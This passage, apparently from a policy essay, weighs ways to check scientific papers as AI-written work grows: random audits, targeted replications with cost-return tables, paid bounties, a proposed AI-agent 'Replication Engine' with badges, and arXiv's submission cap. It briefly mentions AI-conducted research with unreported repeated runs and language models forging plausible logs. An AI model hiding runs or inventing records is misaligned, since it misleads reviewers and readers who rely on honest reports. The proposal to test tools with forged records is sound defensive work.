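Here p is the error rate and n is the number of papers in the sample. If auditors find serious errors in 40 of 400 papers, the estimate is 10%, and the margin is 1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 / 400), or about 3 percentage points. The total number of papers doesn't appear in the formula, so a sample of 400 gives the same margin for a million papers as for 40,000. Narrowing the margin to one point would take a sample of nearly 3,500.

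At 13 working days per paper, auditing 400 would occupy about 22 people for a year. The audit would correct only the errors in the sample, but an estimate like this would settle questions that comments and retractions can't, such as whether AI-produced papers are worse than human ones. The audit could also test the checkers. If software had flagged 28 of the 40 faulty papers, its recall on real errors would be about 70%, with a plausible range of roughly 55% to 82%.

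Random selection also discourages people from publishing careless work in bulk. If auditors examine 1% of papers, someone who publishes two a year has about a 2% chance of at least one audit that year, but someone who publishes 100 has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A paper mill could spread its output over many names, so random audits would work best against individuals and laboratories that want credit for every paper.

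The quality of the results depends on the auditors' access to data. SCORE obtained the original data for 24% of the papers it sampled. Auditors should report the papers they couldn't check as a separate category, because replacing them with papers that are easier to check would make the sample no longer random. Their estimate would also leave out any errors they failed to notice.

### Checking the papers that matter most

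The Institute for Progress instead asks which biomedical papers are worth the cost of replicating. It puts that cost at about $75,000, a quarter of the cost of an original paper. It then estimates how much research money a failed replication would keep others from wasting on a false lead, and compares this with the value of spending the replication money on new research. A return of 1 means the two uses of the money are equally good.

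| Paper, three years after publication | Expected citations over 15 years | Chance the finding is unreliable | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50 | 11% | 0.16 |
| Influential and somewhat doubtful | 200 | 20% | 1.36 |
| Very influential and doubtful | 600 | 33% | 7.77 |

By this measure, replicating papers at random would therefore be a poor investment, but well-chosen replications could be an excellent one. The return also falls with delay, from 1.36 to 0.71 for the middle paper if the team waits until six years after publication. The institute estimates that about 9,000 of the 130,000 papers funded each year by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) would be worth replicating, at a cost of $675 million.

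These returns depend on several guesses. The institute assumes that a failed replication eventually reduces citations by about 35%, whereas von Hippel found a drop of 5% to 9% in psychology, which may have been due to chance. But the calculation counts only research money. A false result about surgery can kill patients, so a medical paper could deserve much higher priority than its citation count would give it.

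Citations may become a worse guide to influence if AI systems write many papers that cite one another. A better signal would be whether a guideline, product or safety decision relies on the claim. Forecasts of which claims will fail to replicate could also help. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* aims for software that can produce them in seconds, but so far the software has done only modestly better than guessing 50% every time.

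Targeted checks prevent more harm per dollar than random audits, but they give a misleading error rate because they focus on doubtful papers. A funder with enough money for both could spend most of it on checking important claims and the rest on a small random sample to find out what the targeted checks miss.

### Paying people to check

Paying people to judge flags wouldn't have to be expensive. At an assumed $150,000 a year each, the 62 judges in the first example would cost about $9 million a year.

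If only 1% of 40,000 papers a month needed a paid replication in a laboratory, at $75,000 each, the cost would be $30 million a month. Funders therefore have to choose which studies to replicate, and a poor method of choosing can waste much of the money. The Institute for Progress criticises an NIH scheme in which researchers nominate their own studies for replication, because they are unlikely to nominate their most doubtful work. Ordinary grants also take 8 to 20 months to award. The institute prefers bounties, for which scientists vote on the studies they want repeated and laboratories compete to do the work, or giving the budget to a smaller organisation that can act faster.

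Bounties would make use of doubts that researchers now share only in private. Researchers could also use them to vote against a rival's work, so the organizers would need to check the reasons for each nomination.

The Federation of American Scientists (2023) published a proposal for replication centres that would report all their results, including successful replications, in their own open-access journals. This would get around editors who refuse to publish corrections. But few people who cite a study also cite its replication, so results in a separate journal may not reach the people who cite the original. Metascience Observatory is using AI to collect scattered replications from all fields in one public database, which could help if journals and search tools linked to it. The organisation estimates that perhaps 1% of papers are one-off replication attempts, so there are already thousands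 to collect.

The US government's NIH (2026) has drafted a programme called R3PEATS to improve rigour and replicability in biomedical research. It added definitions and other details after commenters asked for them.

### The replication engine

The most ambitious plan for automation comes from Abel Brodeur, who led the economics and political science project, and Bruno Barbarioli. *The Replication Engine* proposes a public system that would check every quantitative paper when its authors submit it to a journal. One AI agent would extract the results, another would run the authors' code, a third would look for coding errors and odd data, and a fourth would try reasonable alternative analyses.

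Each part of the analysis would then get a badge. Green would mean the new output matches the paper, amber small differences, and red a serious error or a gap that nobody can repair. Editors and authors would see the badges first, and readers would see them if the journal published the paper. Public maps would show how unverified claims spread through citations.

The pilot would cost $10 million over three years. It would cover 2,500 papers from 50 journals in the first year and reach 15,000 papers by the third. The cost works out to about $670 per paper, far more than the few dollars a run costs, because most of the money would pay for building the system and connecting it to journals. Brodeur and Barbarioli put the world's output at 3 million papers a year, so 15,000 is only 0.5% of one year's output. They expect publishers and universities to pay for expansion once the pilot has proved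 its value.

The design has an advantage over PubPeer because the report reaches an editor before publication, when changes are easy to request and no retraction is needed. The judging is again the weak part. If the agents made mistakes as often as Claude Code did in Alizadeh's test, about 550 of 2,500 sound papers would get at least one undeserved warning. The plan mentions volunteer graduate students for quality control, which seems inadequate for a system that Brodeur and Barbarioli want US science agencies to make a condition of new grants from the third year.

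People may also read too much into badges. Lee (2026), in *Critically Engaged Pragmatism*, warns that scientists have a history of taking markers of credibility out of context, and that AI evaluation tools are particularly prone to this misuse. A green badge would mean that the code produces the published numbers, but a hiring committee or a journalist could easily take it to mean that the finding is true. A study with invented data and tidy files might get green throughout. A plain description such as "the code reproduces Table 2" would be less convenient but harder to misread.

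The engine also can't run without data and code. Requiring authors to share them is probably the best-supported remedy, since reproduction rates are far higher where both are available, and journals with data editors have shown that enforcement works. For AI-conducted research, journals could also require the logs of every run, which would expose unreported repeats like those Epoch found. Medical records and commercial data will need exceptions. A journal could let an independent checker inspect those in private, at extra cost, so that authors couldn't avoid scrutiny by calling their data confidential.

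### Limiting submissions or automating the checks

arXiv's monthly cap on submissions has divided people who want to protect the scientific record. Avasthi, who has long campaigned for preprints, argues that arXiv is limiting science to the pace of its volunteer moderators when it should be using AI to check more papers. The cap applies to everyone, she points out, although a small share of authors causes the strain. A paper mill can get round it, while an honest laboratory may finish three papers at once after two years of work. Because rejected papers count towards the limit, authors may also hold back unusual work that a moderator might turn down.

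Avasthi also objects to arXiv's preference for complete, polished papers. A negative result or a single figure with its data can save another laboratory months of work. The unpublished failures to find the Alzheimer's protein support her argument.

arXiv's defence is that it has to deal with the papers now, before better tools exist. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that the growing number of submissions held for review "puts a major strain on both the staff and the volunteer moderators". A quality-assurance tool produces some of those holds, so automation is already adding to the moderators' work. A cap reduces the number of papers and the number of flags together. arXiv also never promised to check quality. Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content "Welcome but Unenforceable"* (2026) notes that its stated mission is to share research quickly and freely, which makes it an awkward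 place to build a full system of scrutiny.

Avasthi is right that the cap is a blunt tool, but her alternative would also need people to judge the flags, and arXiv has too few. The two sides disagree less than it seems, since arXiv calls the cap a stopgap. Avasthi complains, though, that arXiv has given no criteria for lifting it.

Avasthi's most useful suggestion is to give faster treatment to papers that come with their raw data, code, version history and a record of what the AI did. arXiv could also let authors exceed the cap of two papers a month if they attach such records. She believes that faking the records convincingly at scale would be much harder than faking a paper. That is probably true of instrument records held by a third party, but a language model can invent a plausible log or version history as easily as a results section. Before relying on these records, arXiv could ask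 a team to forge some and see how many its tools and moderators accept.
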